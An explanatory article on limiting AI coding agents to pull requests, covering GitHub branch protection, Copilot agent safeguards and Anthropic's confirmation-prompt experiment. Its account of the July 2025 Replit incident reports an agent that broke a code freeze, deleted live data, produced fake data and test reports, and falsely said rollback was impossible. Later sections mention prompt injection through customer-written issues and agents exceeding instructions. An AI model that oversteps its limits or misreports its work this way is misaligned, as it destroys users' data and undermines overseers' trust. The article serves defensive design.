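# Confining AI coding agents to pull requests instead of live production credentials

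## How a code change reaches a live system

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to write, run and correct software with little help from a person. A team using one must decide how far its changes can go before someone reviews them. Some agents can only propose a change, which a person must accept before it affects customers. Others hold, or can find, a password or key that lets them change the live system immediately. Software teams faced the same choice with their staff long before agents existed, and most of the controls they now apply to agents were first used for people.

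*Production* is the live system and data that real users depend on. Developers do most of their work in a *development environment*, a separate copy of the system where they can build and test changes without touching live data. Many teams also keep a *staging* environment, which imitates production more closely, for rehearsals. A developer who wrecks the development database loses a morning rebuilding it, but the same mistake in production can destroy customers' orders. Keeping the copies apart depends largely on credentials. A *credential* is a password, key or token that lets any person or program holding it, including a faulty script, act on a system, so a careful team gives production different credentials from development.

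### From an edit to a release

Suppose an online shop's order form cuts off any surname longer than thirty characters. A developer finds the line of code that sets the limit, raises the limit to a hundred, and tests the form on a laptop using a development database of invented customers. So far the developer has needed only a login for the laptop and the password to the development database.

The shop keeps its code in a *repository*, a store of the project's files and their history, on the code-hosting service GitHub. A *branch* is a separate line of changes within the repository. Every repository has one default branch, usually named "main", which here holds the version that the team releases. Work on another branch leaves main untouched, and GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests* recommends using a branch to isolate work in progress. The developer creates a branch,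 records the edit on it as a *commit* (a saved step with an author and a message) and pushes (uploads) it to GitHub. The credential here is the developer's own GitHub key or token, and GitHub accepts the push because that account has write permission on the repository. The same permission would let the developer push straight to main, unless someone has set a rule against it.

Next the developer opens a *pull request*, a request to merge one branch into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request brings together the discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks and the "diff", a list of every changed line, where reviewers can comment on each one. The diff for the surname fix might be three lines long. Customers still see the old form, and will keep seeing it if the team closes the request without merging it.

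Opening the request also starts the *pipeline*, the automated jobs that test code and later release it to production. On GitHub, these jobs commonly run in GitHub Actions, which follows a *workflow* file stored with the code. A test job also needs a credential, for example to download a private repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job and restricts it to that repository. The token expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own machines it lasts at most six hours, so a leaked copy soon becomes useless.

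Meanwhile a colleague reads the diff and approves it from a separate account. *Branch protection*, a set of rules that an administrator attaches to main, determines whether anyone has to wait for that approval. Without such rules, pull requests are optional. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the most important ones. A team can require a set number of approving reviews from people with write permission, after which collaborators can change main only through an approved pull request. It can also require particular tests to succeed first. By default, the testing rule requires the branch to include the latest version of main, so that the tests cover the combined code the team is about to release.

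These settings can protect less than their names suggest. A required check counts as satisfied if the pipeline skips it. Anyone with write permission can report a check as successful, unless the team has specified which app must report it. If a developer adds a commit after a colleague has approved the request, the approval stands unless the team has set GitHub to cancel it. GitHub recommends that setting for teams worried about someone slipping new code into an approved request. A milder option requires someone other than the last person to push to approve the latest version. Administrators are exempt from all these rules by default, so an administrator's credential can be used to change a protected branch in ways an ordinary developer's cannot.

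*Merging* makes the branch's changes part of the main version. Someone with write permission presses the merge button, or GitHub merges automatically once the pull request meets every condition. Nobody has used a production credential yet, and the shop's customers still see the old form.

The release, or deployment, is another pipeline job, which installs the new version on the production servers. Some teams start it automatically after every merge, and others wait for a person to start it. This job needs a production credential, which the team stores in GitHub as a *secret*. GitHub's *Secrets* explains that a workflow can read a secret only if the workflow file explicitly includes that secret. It also advises teams to give each stored credential only the permissions it needs, and to prefer a dedicated service account over a personal one. GitHub redacts secrets that a job prints to its logs,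 but does not guarantee this, because a job can transform the value into a form that the filter misses.

A team can add a second gate after the merge. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes how to attach a secret to a named environment such as "production" and list up to six people or teams as its reviewers. A release job then cannot read the secret until one reviewer approves, and that reviewer may be the person who started the release unless the team has forbidden it. The team can also limit releases to protected branches, but if the repository has none, every branch qualifies. By default, administrators can bypass this gate too.

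Through this sequence, the developer changes production without ever holding production credentials. The pipeline holds them and uses them to deploy code that a second person has read, provided the team has turned on the right settings.

The database may also limit surnames to thirty characters, in which case raising the form's limit is not enough. To widen the surname column, the developer writes a *migration*, a scripted change to a database's structure, and includes it in the same pull request. The release job then runs it on the production database. Widening a column loses no data, but a migration that removes a column deletes everything in it. Reversing the merge later restores the old code but not the data. Review therefore matters more for migrations than for most code, because undoing the change may not work.

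### Changing production directly

The second route skips all of these steps. It requires *direct access*, the ability to read or change production itself with a credential that one holds or can reach. Suppose a customer complains about a truncated surname, and an engineer with the production database password connects from a laptop to correct it. The engineer types a command that sets the surname but forgets the clause that limits it to one customer, so every customer in the shop gets the same surname. The database applies the command in moments, without a colleague reviewing a diff or any tests running first. The engineer may be unable to undo the change unless the command ran in a transaction that is still open or the team has a recent backup.

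Google names the same two ways into its production services: administrative access and the software supply chain, which is the process that turns source code into running software. Branch protection guards the supply chain but not administrative access.

GitLab, which runs a rival to GitHub, lost live data through an administrative mistake. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes engineers working late to restart the copying of the live database to a standby server. One step was to empty the standby's data directory. An engineer ran the deletion on the live server by mistake and stopped it a second or two after noticing, but about 300 GB had already gone. The standby was already empty. There were no daily backups, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing, and the mail system had rejected the warnings. The company recovered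 from a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take by hand about six hours earlier, for an unrelated test in staging. Copying the data back took around 18 hours. GitLab lost about six hours of changes to its database, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code was stored separately and survived.

The engineer had good reason to be on a database server with permission to delete data. A pull request would have suited this kind of repair badly, because each command depends on the result of the last. GitLab concluded that it needed better recovery. It planned hourly snapshots, automated backup tests and command prompts that show more clearly which server an engineer is using, and prioritized these over blocking particular commands.

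Google went further towards removing the access. *Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by two of its engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), blamed many outages on human mistakes such as mistyped commands and tests run against production by accident. The slides (USENIX, 2019) include an engineer who wants "just" to reboot some servers and delete old data, and writes a quick script that nobody reviews. A mistake in the script spreads the deletion to every machine at once and leaves no record of who changed what. The talk's rule is that every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency procedure. Google concedes elsewhere that this takes extensive automation, new interfaces and a reliable system for multi-person approval, which is a lot to ask of a small company.

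Such rules draw on two principles that applied to human staff decades before coding agents existed. *Least privilege* holds that every program and user should work with the fewest permissions the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) presented this chiefly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error. *Separation of duties* holds that no one person should have enough power to misuse a system alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry by the US standards agency NIST, gives the example that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it.

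Requiring a second developer to approve a change applies separation of duties to code. Least privilege is the reason to keep the production password off the developer's laptop. Least privilege is harder to apply because someone has to judge in advance what access a job requires. GitLab's engineers, for example, did need to delete a database directory, but on a different server from the one where they deleted it.

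### Where coding agents fit

Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* defines an agent as a system that combines a language model with tools to pursue a goal set by a user. Given the surname fault, a coding agent would search the repository for the order form, edit the limit and run the tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and produces another edit. This loop repeats until the tests pass or the agent stops. Because the model only produces text, the agent relies on its tools to read files, run commands and call other services. The harm it can do therefore depends on what those tools can reach and which credentials they can use.

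Where the tools run therefore matters more here than where the model runs, and the two places are often different. Microsoft's *Choose an agent harness* points out that a session that edits files on a developer's machine may still send its requests to a model in a distant data centre.

A *local agent* runs on a developer's own machine and can usually use whatever that developer can use. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, can run any command that its user could run from the terminal. If the laptop holds a production password, the agent may be able to reach the live database with a single command. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can rewind a bad edit. Only the user's permission settings restrict its actions on remote systems, including databases and deployments, and Anthropic warns that those actions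 can't be rewound.

A *cloud agent* works in a temporary machine run by its provider. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes one that runs in a short-lived environment on GitHub Actions, makes its changes on a branch and can open a pull request. GitHub also sells a Copilot "agent mode" that edits files directly in the developer's local environment, so the name Copilot alone is not enough to identify which kind a team is using. The cloud agent takes the developer's place at the start of the first route, and the separation of duties still applies. Where a repository requires approvals, approval from the person who requested the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. Anthropic also has a cloud version of its agent. In the environments that Anthropic hosts, the user's GitHub credentials stay encrypted on the company's servers and never enter the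 session, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*.

Cloud agents start out safer than local ones because a fresh cloud machine has none of the passwords that accumulate on a developer's laptop. But a team can put a production key in a cloud agent's environment settings, which gives the agent direct access to production from a machine the team does not own. Conversely, a local agent may only be able to propose changes if its laptop has no route to production and the repository's main branch is strictly protected.

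## What it means to confine an agent to pull requests

*Pull-request confinement* is an arrangement in which an agent can change production only by proposing a change that someone else reviews and merges. The agent must be able to write to a branch, but not the one the team releases, and it must not be able to merge or to reach any credential that changes production. The definition does not depend on whether the agent runs in the cloud or on a laptop, because that does not determine what it can do to production.

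### How each condition can fail

Suppose the online shop asks an agent to fix the surname fault, and the agent writes a migration that deletes the surname column and creates a wider, empty one. As long as all the conditions hold, the mistake is a few lines in a diff. If a colleague notices it and closes the pull request, the customers' surnames stay in the database.

If the agent can push to main, it doesn't need to open a pull request. The migration becomes part of the released version as soon as the agent pushes it. A shop that releases automatically after every change to main could lose its surnames within minutes, before anyone has read the migration.

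An agent that can merge causes the same loss but leaves a clearer record. It opens a pull request, the tests pass on a development database of invented customers, and the agent merges before anyone has read the diff. Letting the agent approve its own work is nearly the same as letting it merge. If main requires one approval and the team has set GitHub to merge pull requests automatically once they meet every condition, the agent's approval can supply the last condition and trigger the merge.

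A failure of the credential condition is the easiest to overlook because the repository's branch settings don't show it. The main branch may have every protection GitHub offers while the agent's machine holds the production database password under a name that looks like a test setting. If the agent runs its migration to test it, the migration deletes the surnames from the production database while the pull request is still a draft, and refusing to merge the pull request won't restore them.

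The arrangement also fails if the agent has no branch it can write to. The agent can still read the code and suggest an edit in a chat window, which is safe, but a developer then has to make the change, test it and propose it.

An agent can also use a credential without holding it. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to data and services. An MCP server is a program that sits between the agent and a tool such as a database, and carries out the agent's requests using its own key. GitHub's *Configure secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* describes how a team can pass a key to the MCP server alone by starting the key's name with a set prefix. The agent then cannot read the key, but if the server accepts commands that delete production records, the agent still has direct access to production.

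The definition covers only changes to production. An agent that can read customers' records but not alter them still counts as confined, even though it could leak them, so a team worried about leaks needs other controls as well. The definition also requires that someone other than the agent be able to reject a change, but not that they read the diff carefully.

Confining an agent to pull requests is attractive because none of the conditions depends on why the agent would do harm. Whether a model misunderstands the task or follows instructions that a stranger planted in a file, the harmful change has to get through the same merge.

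### Copilot's agent, from task to merge

GitHub Copilot's agent meets these conditions by default, though a team's settings can undo some of them. GitHub launched it as the "coding agent" on 19 May 2025, according to DEVOPSdigest's *GitHub Introduces Coding Agent For GitHub Copilot* (2025). GitHub's launch announcement listed four default rules. The agent could push only to branches it had created. The developer who asked for a pull request could not approve it. The agent could contact only a list of trusted internet addresses, which the team could edit. Workflows would not run on the agent's code until a person approved them.

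GitHub had renamed the product the "cloud agent" by 31 March 2026. That August, GitHub (2026) announced that a single policy would cover the agent and the web and mobile versions of Copilot Chat, and its newest documentation refers to "Copilot in the cloud". Several rules changed over this period, and some official pages still describe the old ones, so the date of a description matters.

**Starting a task.** The surname fix might begin as an *issue*, a written task or bug report in the repository. A developer assigns it to Copilot much as they would to a colleague. Developers can also start a task by mentioning @copilot in a pull request comment or by asking in a chat window. GitHub has since added automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new issue.

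According to GitHub's *Application card*, a description of Copilot's agents and their safeguards as of July 2026, the agent responds only to people with write access to the repository, so a customer cannot start it by commenting on a public repository. But a developer can assign it an issue that a customer wrote, and the issue may contain instructions meant for the agent, a technique known as *prompt injection*. GitHub filters out hidden characters that could conceal such instructions, but this does not remove visible ones, so the remaining limits have to work even when someone has misled the agent.

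At launch, the agent always ran in a temporary virtual machine on GitHub Actions. By November 2026, GitHub also offered a *cloud sandbox* as an alternative, a lighter environment that users can leave and resume. A session on Actions can last at most 59 minutes. GitHub then destroys the machine, so the next session can't use anything the agent saved there.

A firewall, on by default, limits which internet addresses the agent can contact. GitHub presents it mainly as a defence against data exfiltration, where code or secrets leak from the machine. It may also stop the agent from reaching a production server on the open internet, but a team should not count on that.

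Administrators can weaken both protections. Microsoft's training unit *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that a team can customize or disable the firewall. A team can also run the agent on its own machines, which may be on the same private network as the production database. GitHub recommends using GitHub's machines because each session starts on a fresh one. It advises teams that use their own to choose machines that last for only one job.

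In June 2025, GitHub's *Using Copilot coding agent effectively in your organization* specified that the agent could create and push to branches only if their names began with "copilot/". By July 2026, GitHub had loosened this rule slightly. If someone mentions @copilot on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch, even if a person created it. Otherwise it starts a new copilot/ branch. In either case, it can push to only one branch, and never to main.

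The June 2025 documentation also describes the agent's access to the repository as read-only, which seems to conflict with its ability to push. According to Microsoft's training unit, the agent's credentials allow a "simple push" but not direct use of the push command in Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built. This probably means that a separate program does the pushing and enforces the branch limit, and that the agent never holds a token that could write anywhere in the repository.

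The repository's own rules apply in addition to Copilot's. Some of them block the agent entirely, such as a rule that accepts commits only from certain authors. If the team set that rule through a *ruleset*, GitHub's newer way of grouping branch rules, an administrator can restore access by listing Copilot as a "bypass actor". This exempts Copilot from the whole ruleset, including any review requirement in it, so a careful team would put the incompatible rule in a separate ruleset.

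Official pages appear to disagree about whether GitHub's Copilot agent opens a pull request unprompted. At launch, the agent pushed its commits to a draft pull request as it worked. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), published on 31 March, introduced the option of having it work on a branch without opening a pull request. Users can then read the diff, ask for changes and create the pull request when they are ready. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* accordingly describes an agent that does not open one automatically. However, when someone starts the agent from an outside planning tool such as Jira, it can only create a pull request directly. The agent remains confined in either case, since neither a side branch nor an open pull request is part of main.

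The agent also checks its own code before it finishes, a step GitHub added in October 2025 and described in *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*. The analysis tool CodeQL looks for vulnerabilities, other tools check new outside packages against a database of known flaws and search the code for exposed passwords, and Copilot reviews the code's quality. The agent then tries to fix any problems they find. Administrators can switch these checks off. Even when the checks are on, the security tools are not designed to catch a migration that deletes a column, because the command is valid and introduces no vulnerability. The repository's own workflows wait for a person's approval unless an administrator has removed that requirement. GitHub offers that option with a warning, and the section on pipelines examines it.

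According to GitHub, the agent's token works by default only in the repository where the agent is running, so the agent cannot use it to log in to outside systems. The agent also cannot read Actions secrets, where the shop's pipeline keeps its production password. It receives only the secrets that someone has stored specifically for it.

Until May 2026, administrators stored those secrets one repository at a time, in an environment called "copilot". GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a separate "Agents" category for secrets that an organization can share across any or all of its repositories. GitHub moved existing secrets over automatically, but its application card still named the old environment two months later.

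Keeping the agent's secrets separate from the pipeline's does more than any other default to satisfy the credential condition, but one misplaced secret can undo it. Teams have good reasons to give the agent secrets, such as the password for a private package store it needs to build the code. The agent gets most of them as environment variables, which the commands it runs can read. GitHub hides their values in the session logs, but the agent can still use them. A production password stored among the agent's secrets by mistake is available to every session in that repository, and since May 2026 the same mistake at the organization level can expose it to every repository.

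**Approval and merging.** In June 2025 the agent could not approve or merge a pull request, or even mark its own draft as ready for review. GitHub's guidance for administrators still included the ban on merging in November 2026. Two newer features, covered in the section on review, complicate this. Administrators can allow an approval from Copilot's separate review tool to count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). With Agent Merge, Copilot "automatically fixes blockers", in GitHub's words.

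The rule that the requester's approval does not count was still in force in September 2026. Without it, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, then approve and merge it without a second person's review, bypassing separation of duties.

The rule matters only where the repository requires approvals. In a repository that doesn't, the developer who asked for the surname fix can merge it without anyone having read it. For this reason, GitHub advised in June 2025 that repositories set up rules requiring a second person with write permission to approve everything Copilot proposes. A developer who works alone has nobody to ask. Reading the diff before merging still satisfies the definition of confinement, since the developer is not the agent, but the change is then reviewed only by the person who requested it.

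**Signatures and logs.** Each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author. Since 20 March 2026, the commit message has also linked to the session log, which shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026). The agent has signed its commits since 3 April, which lets GitHub confirm that a commit came from the agent and has not been altered since (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). Before that date, repositories that required signed commits could not use the agent, and Microsoft's training unit still lists unsigned commits among the agent's limitations.

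Signatures and logs help a reviewer find out why the agent deleted a column, and help whoever investigates after a loss, but they don't prevent a bad change. According to the November 2026 version of GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, users can archive the cloud agent's sessions but not delete them, so a developer cannot remove the record of a request. Anyone with access to the repository can see the sessions.

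Cloud sandboxes make some of these limits less certain. As of November 2026, according to GitHub's *Managing cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise*, Copilot uses a sandbox whenever a member starts a cloud session from any Copilot client, under a policy that is on by default. In GitHub's preview documentation from June 2026, the cloud agent's policies also applied to sandboxes, but the sandbox relied on the user's existing sign-in to Copilot's command-line tool. Stopping a session saved its files and environment variables for later, so a sandbox can keep a secret much longer than an Actions machine does.

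According to GitHub, a sandbox session can also work across several repositories with the same owner. The cloud agent on Actions can change only one repository. Under GitHub's administrator guidance, Copilot may not push to the default branch or merge in either environment. A team that also relies on the single-branch limit should test that limit in a sandbox session, and should set its own rules to protect main whatever the result.

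### Other cloud agents

OpenAI's Codex in the cloud, Google's Jules and Anthropic's Claude Code on the web are also cloud agents. To compare one of them with Copilot, a team needs to know where the repository credential is kept, which branches the agent can write to and who can merge.

Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the session, so an agent that follows planted instructions cannot print them or send them to a stranger. This alone does not limit which branches the agent can push to, because the service that holds the credentials may still push on the agent's behalf. For any of these products, either the provider or the repository's rules must set that limit.

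GitHub also lets Claude and Codex work as agents directly in its repositories. Since June 2026, their code has gone through the same automatic security checks as Copilot's (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). These checks look for faults in the code but don't control where an agent can push or whether it can merge.

A team can prevent any agent from merging unreviewed changes into main by requiring an approving review and keeping the agent off the list of accounts that may bypass that rule. Who can give the approval depends on which account opens the pull request. If the agent uses the developer's account, GitHub treats the developer as the author, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests. If the agent has its own account, the developer who requested the work may be able to give the one required approval, unless GitHub prevents this, as it does for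 Copilot. Requiring two approvals would ensure that someone else also reviews the work, but it would take a second reviewer's time on every change.

### The safety argument in four premises

The argument that confinement makes coding agents safer, and is worth what it costs, rests on four premises:

1. The agent can reach no production credential.
2. A proposal has no effect on production until someone merges it.
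3. Review stops enough harmful changes.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the delay and the lost ability.

If the agent cannot reach any production credentials and its proposed changes have no effect until they are merged, every harmful change it makes has to get past a reviewer. If reviewers stop enough of those changes, confinement reduces the harm. Whether a team should adopt it depends on what else the team would give up.

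The claims about credentials and proposals are about how a team has set up its systems, and a single exception can make either one false. A forgotten password gives the agent access to production without review, and a release job that runs on unmerged code has much the same effect. An administrator can look for such exceptions, but finding one is easier than being sure that none remain.

Review is a matter of degree. Nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and how much they need to catch depends on what a missed change would cost. Suppose a fraction *p* of the agent's changes would do serious harm if released, each costing the team an amount *H*, and reviewers stop a fraction *r* of them. Let *C* be the average cost of confinement per change, including the reviewer's time, the wait, and the work that the agent could have done only with direct access. Confinement is then worth having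 when

*r* × *p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one change in a thousand would destroy data worth $200,000 and that reviewers catch half of these. Confinement then saves an average of $100 per change. If each review takes fifteen minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, and confinement has no other cost, the team spends $25 to save $100. If reviewers catch only one harmful change in ten, the saving falls to $20, less than the cost of the review. If half the expected harm would come through a stray credential instead of a merge, the saving halves at any catch rate.

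Teams can also reasonably disagree because the terms in the formula differ between them. *H* is far larger for a bank than for someone building a hobby site, for whom a lost database may be only an annoyance. A team that would review its agent's code for quality anyway already does much of the work counted in *C*. A team that wants an agent to repair a failing server at three in the morning may find losing that ability a greater burden than all the reviews.

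The later sections test these premises against incidents and experiments. They start with the claim about credentials and a July 2025 incident in which an agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database.

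## Instructions, confirmation prompts and permissions: the Replit deletion of July 2025

Suppose the online shop wants its coding agent to leave the customer database alone during a weekend sale. The owner could write "do not touch the database" in the agent's instructions, set the agent's software to wait for a click before it runs any database command, or give the agent a login that can read the database but not change it.

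An instruction is just text the model reads along with the task. It makes a forbidden command less likely, but if the model generates one anyway, nothing checks the command against the instruction before it runs.

A *confirmation prompt* works outside the model. The agent's software shows the command to a person and doesn't run it until that person approves. How well this protects the database depends on whether the person recognises a dangerous command.

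A *permission* is a rule about what a credential allows, and the system that receives the command enforces it. If an agent with a read-only login sends a command to delete a table, the database rejects the command regardless of why the model generated it. But permissions are crude. An owner can easily tell an agent to "delete the test orders, but ask me about any that somebody has paid for", and few permission systems can express that rule. Instructions are therefore useful for steering an agent's work, even though they cannot guarantee that it stays within a limit.

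In July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data despite written instructions to change nothing. No permission stood behind those instructions.

### Nine days on Replit

Replit runs a browser-based service for "vibe coding", in which a customer describes an app in plain language and an agent builds it. Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses, tried the service in July 2025 and posted about it almost daily on X. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges in three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly subscription, and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The app he was building let users browse a database of business contacts.

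Lemkin's first serious complaints were that the agent had spent a day covering up faults with fake data and reports, and had misreported the result of a test. In a later video he described a database of 4,000 fictional people. In The Register's sequence of Lemkin's posts, the complaint about fake data comes before the deletion, although SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) presents the fabrication as an attempt to hide the deletion.

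Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code. A team on GitHub can enforce a freeze by locking its main branch, but Lemkin could only give the agent instructions. A project file named replit.md contained the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. Replit's software did not supply a confirmation prompt, so Lemkin would be asked only if the model generated a question instead of a command.

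On 18 July Lemkin reported that the database was gone. In its first message, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), the agent wrote only that the database "now appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since the last login. When Lemkin pressed for an explanation, the agent admitted that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission during the freeze and had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When asked to rate the severity out of 100, it answered 95.

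*Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the database tool company Prisma, explains why a "push" command can delete data. Such commands change a database's structure to match the one recorded in the code and delete any data that no longer fits. For example, if a table is missing from the code, a push may remove that table and everything in it. Developers normally use these commands only on development databases.

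Lemkin's app had no separate development database. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Replit was using one database for previews, testing and production. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* says the company had not realised this. A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that customers could already separate development from production, but had to configure this themselves. The agent's ordinary development access therefore included access to production, so it did not need to find a production credential.

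The agent also wrote that Replit could not roll back the database and that every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Hackaday's report that everything was lost is therefore wrong, and so is the reference to "permanent data loss" in *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry on the OECD's incident monitor.

The agent's false claim that rollback was impossible could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. Two months before the incident, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explained that Neon supplied Replit's databases and typically kept up to seven days of their history. A customer who believed the agent and waited more than a week might have lost the data permanently.

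Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces much of the reply. Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically, which the next section examines. It was also working on a mode for planning with the agent without risking the customer's code. Masad said the agent had given wrong advice about rollback because it couldn't access Replit's internal documentation, and he promised Lemkin a refund. By 1 August the agent could search Replit's public documentation, according to the company's change log (Replit, 2025).

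Lemkin had gone back to work, and on 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. He then wrote that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds after he posted. The instruction failed even though everyone involved knew by then what the agent could do. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

### How much of the story is established

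Masad's statement settles that the deletion happened, since Replit had a commercial reason to deny it. The company also confirmed that backups existed and that customers had to set up separate databases themselves.

The details of the instructions come from Lemkin, who posted screenshots but not the exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change code during the freeze. However, The Register quotes his remark about the eleven warnings just after describing the 4,000 invented people, so he may have been talking about the fake data. The freeze itself is better supported, because Masad acknowledged the complaint about it and did not contest it.

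Other details come from the agent's replies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the record counts come from the list of admissions the agent generated when Lemkin questioned it. SaaStr repeated the counts after it had its data back and could have checked them, but it kept the agent's odd "1,196+" for the number of companies, which suggests that it copied them.

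The claim that the agent "panicked" is the best-known detail of the incident and the least well supported. A language model produces plausible continuations of a conversation, and when an angry user asks why it destroyed months of work, an apology with a human motive is plausible whatever happened inside the system. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin probably kept pressing the model on its mistakes until it admitted to them. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* makes the same point with a made-up complaint that ChatGPT had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as its chief executive.

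The confession also seems inconsistent. In the screenshots that heise online quotes, the agent's stated reason for running the push was that the database appeared empty. Taken literally, this means the database was empty before the command that supposedly emptied it. A query may have failed and returned nothing, and the push then deleted records that were still there, or an earlier command may have deleted them. Masad's reply did not identify the command, and TechSpot reported that Replit would conduct a post-mortem. The agent had just been wrong about rollback, so its account of its own actions deserves little more trust.

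A login without permission to alter production would have stopped the command whatever its cause, so none of these doubts weakens the case for withholding access.

### The case against the user

Some commentators blamed Lemkin more than the agent. The Stack called the affair a social media storm and said "production" was a grand word for a pet project. It pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that included database changes, so a user who had read it would have known that the agent's claim about the database was wrong. Lemkin partly agreed, telling Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the claim instead of relying on it. He also described the app as a demo, according to heise online, although the data in it was real.

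Much of this is fair. If nobody yet depended on the app, its database was not strictly a production database, and headlines about a company losing its entire database overstate what happened. SaaStr lost some time and a lot of confidence in Replit. We also cannot infer how often agents disregard instructions from a single episode that was publicised because it went badly.

But the criticism mostly concerns recovery. Rollback restored the records after the instructions had failed to protect them. On a busy site, returning to the last checkpoint would also have discarded every order customers had placed since then. Rollback also cannot unsend a confirmation email or undo the leak of a record.

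The shared database also made recovery simpler than it would be now. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a rollback would restore the "development environment", which in Lemkin's case included the live data. The databases are now separate, and according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback no longer restores production automatically, so the customer must use a different procedure.

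The argument that Lemkin should have known better also fits poorly with a product aimed at people who cannot program. The Register notes that Replit promoted its service with the story of an operations manager who had "0 coding skills". Such a customer is unlikely to ask whether the preview and the live app share a database, let alone set up separate ones. A firmer instruction would not have helped, but a professional might have avoided the loss by separating the databases so that the agent could not change production.

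### When the agent has to ask

A real confirmation prompt would have given Lemkin a chance to stop the command, though perhaps only a small one. The prompt would have shown `npm run db:push`, with no reference to deletion or production. Lemkin believed that development work could not touch the live data, so approving the command would have seemed reasonable.

Professional developers approve nearly everything too. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran commands or edited files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier that year, reported that users accepted 93% of prompts and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on 7 August 2026, put the figure at 97%.

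A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful user should approve 97. Judging users' care requires knowing how they respond to the rare dangerous command, which ordinary usage figures cannot show.

Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

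A user who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading them, would stop 3% of the dangerous ones. The testers did better than that at first, so reading the prompts had some value, but most of that value was gone after 50 prompts. The comparison is rough because the 3% comes from real users and the 5% from paid testers.

The testers also had less to lose than someone working on their own company's database, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, real customers would have to be several times as alert as the testers for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

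Many users don't keep confirmation prompts on. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is partly because the prompts interrupt users dozens of times a day over routine commands. Users get used to dismissing them, and a prompt for a dangerous command looks the same as the rest.

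People do push back when they are asked larger questions less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may reject a plan because it is poorly designed, so this figure does not measure how well people spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A pull request is similar to a plan because it presents a whole piece of work at once. The section on review discusses whether reviewers find harmful lines in pull requests.

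Anthropic's replacement, *auto mode*, became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on 14 August. A second model checks the riskier commands and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943.

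Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting production records, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Auto mode still relies on judging each command, and it can be wrong. On a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, an earlier version missed 17%. In these misses, it had usually detected the danger but treated something the user had said as consent, such as reading "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes attempts to run migrations against a production database, so the risk extends beyond Replit and beginners. The company still advises users to review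 high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.
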